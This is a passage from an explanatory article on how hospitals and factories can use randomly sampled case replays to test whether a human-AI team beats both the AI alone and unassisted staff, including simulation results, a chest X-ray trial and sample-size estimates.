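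This correction is valid because the cases are drawn at random. If managers replayed only the cases that looked odd, they could not extrapolate the result to the rest. Poor predictions make the final estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Within each comparison, the best replay probability is proportional to

√(*s*/*c*)

where *s* is the expected squared error of the prediction and *c* is the cost of the replay, up to a maximum probability of 1. If a type of case has four times the squared error, the hospital should replay it twice as often. If its replay costs four times as much, the hospital should replay it half as often. The method also moves money towards whichever comparison is harder to settle, because the team has to pass both.

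In simulations where the team beat both alternatives and one comparison was much harder than the other, this method detected the team's advantage in 77% of runs. A standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to failing detected it in 65% of runs with the same resources. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method detected it more often, in 44% of runs compared with 39%. When the team only equalled one of the alternatives, the new method wrongly declared it better than both in less than 5% of runs.

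Khosravi and Huo also tried the method on real chest X-ray readings, after shifting the average scores so that the team narrowly beat the AI. With a fifth of the money needed to replay everything, the method's typical error was about a third smaller than the standard method's. But the error was still as large as the team's lead over the AI, so a small budget cannot reliably show which is better when their scores are close.

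The scheme also assumes that the organisation knows how good each assisted decision was. A factory can soon find out by testing its boards, but a hospital may have to wait years for later diagnoses or rely on a panel of experts.

Loss of skill complicates the comparison with unassisted people. If radiologists read less accurately on their own after a year with the AI, a replay will make the AI look more helpful than it would have at the start. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some trials of AI in colonoscopy overstate its benefit for this reason. A hospital should therefore measure unassisted accuracy before launch and keep the result for later comparisons. It should repeat all three measurements after a software update, a change of scanner or a shift in the kind of patients it sees.

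The number of cases needed depends on how small a lead the organisation wants to detect. Suppose that either the team or the AI, but not both, is right on 3% of cases, and that this is the harder of the two comparisons. By Khosravi and Huo's formula, about 2,600 cases with all results known would give an 80% chance of confirming a lead of one percentage point. Confirming a lead of a tenth of a point would take about 260,000. Few factories or hospitals need that much precision, and when the scores are that close, they can decide based on labour costs and which errors do the most harm.
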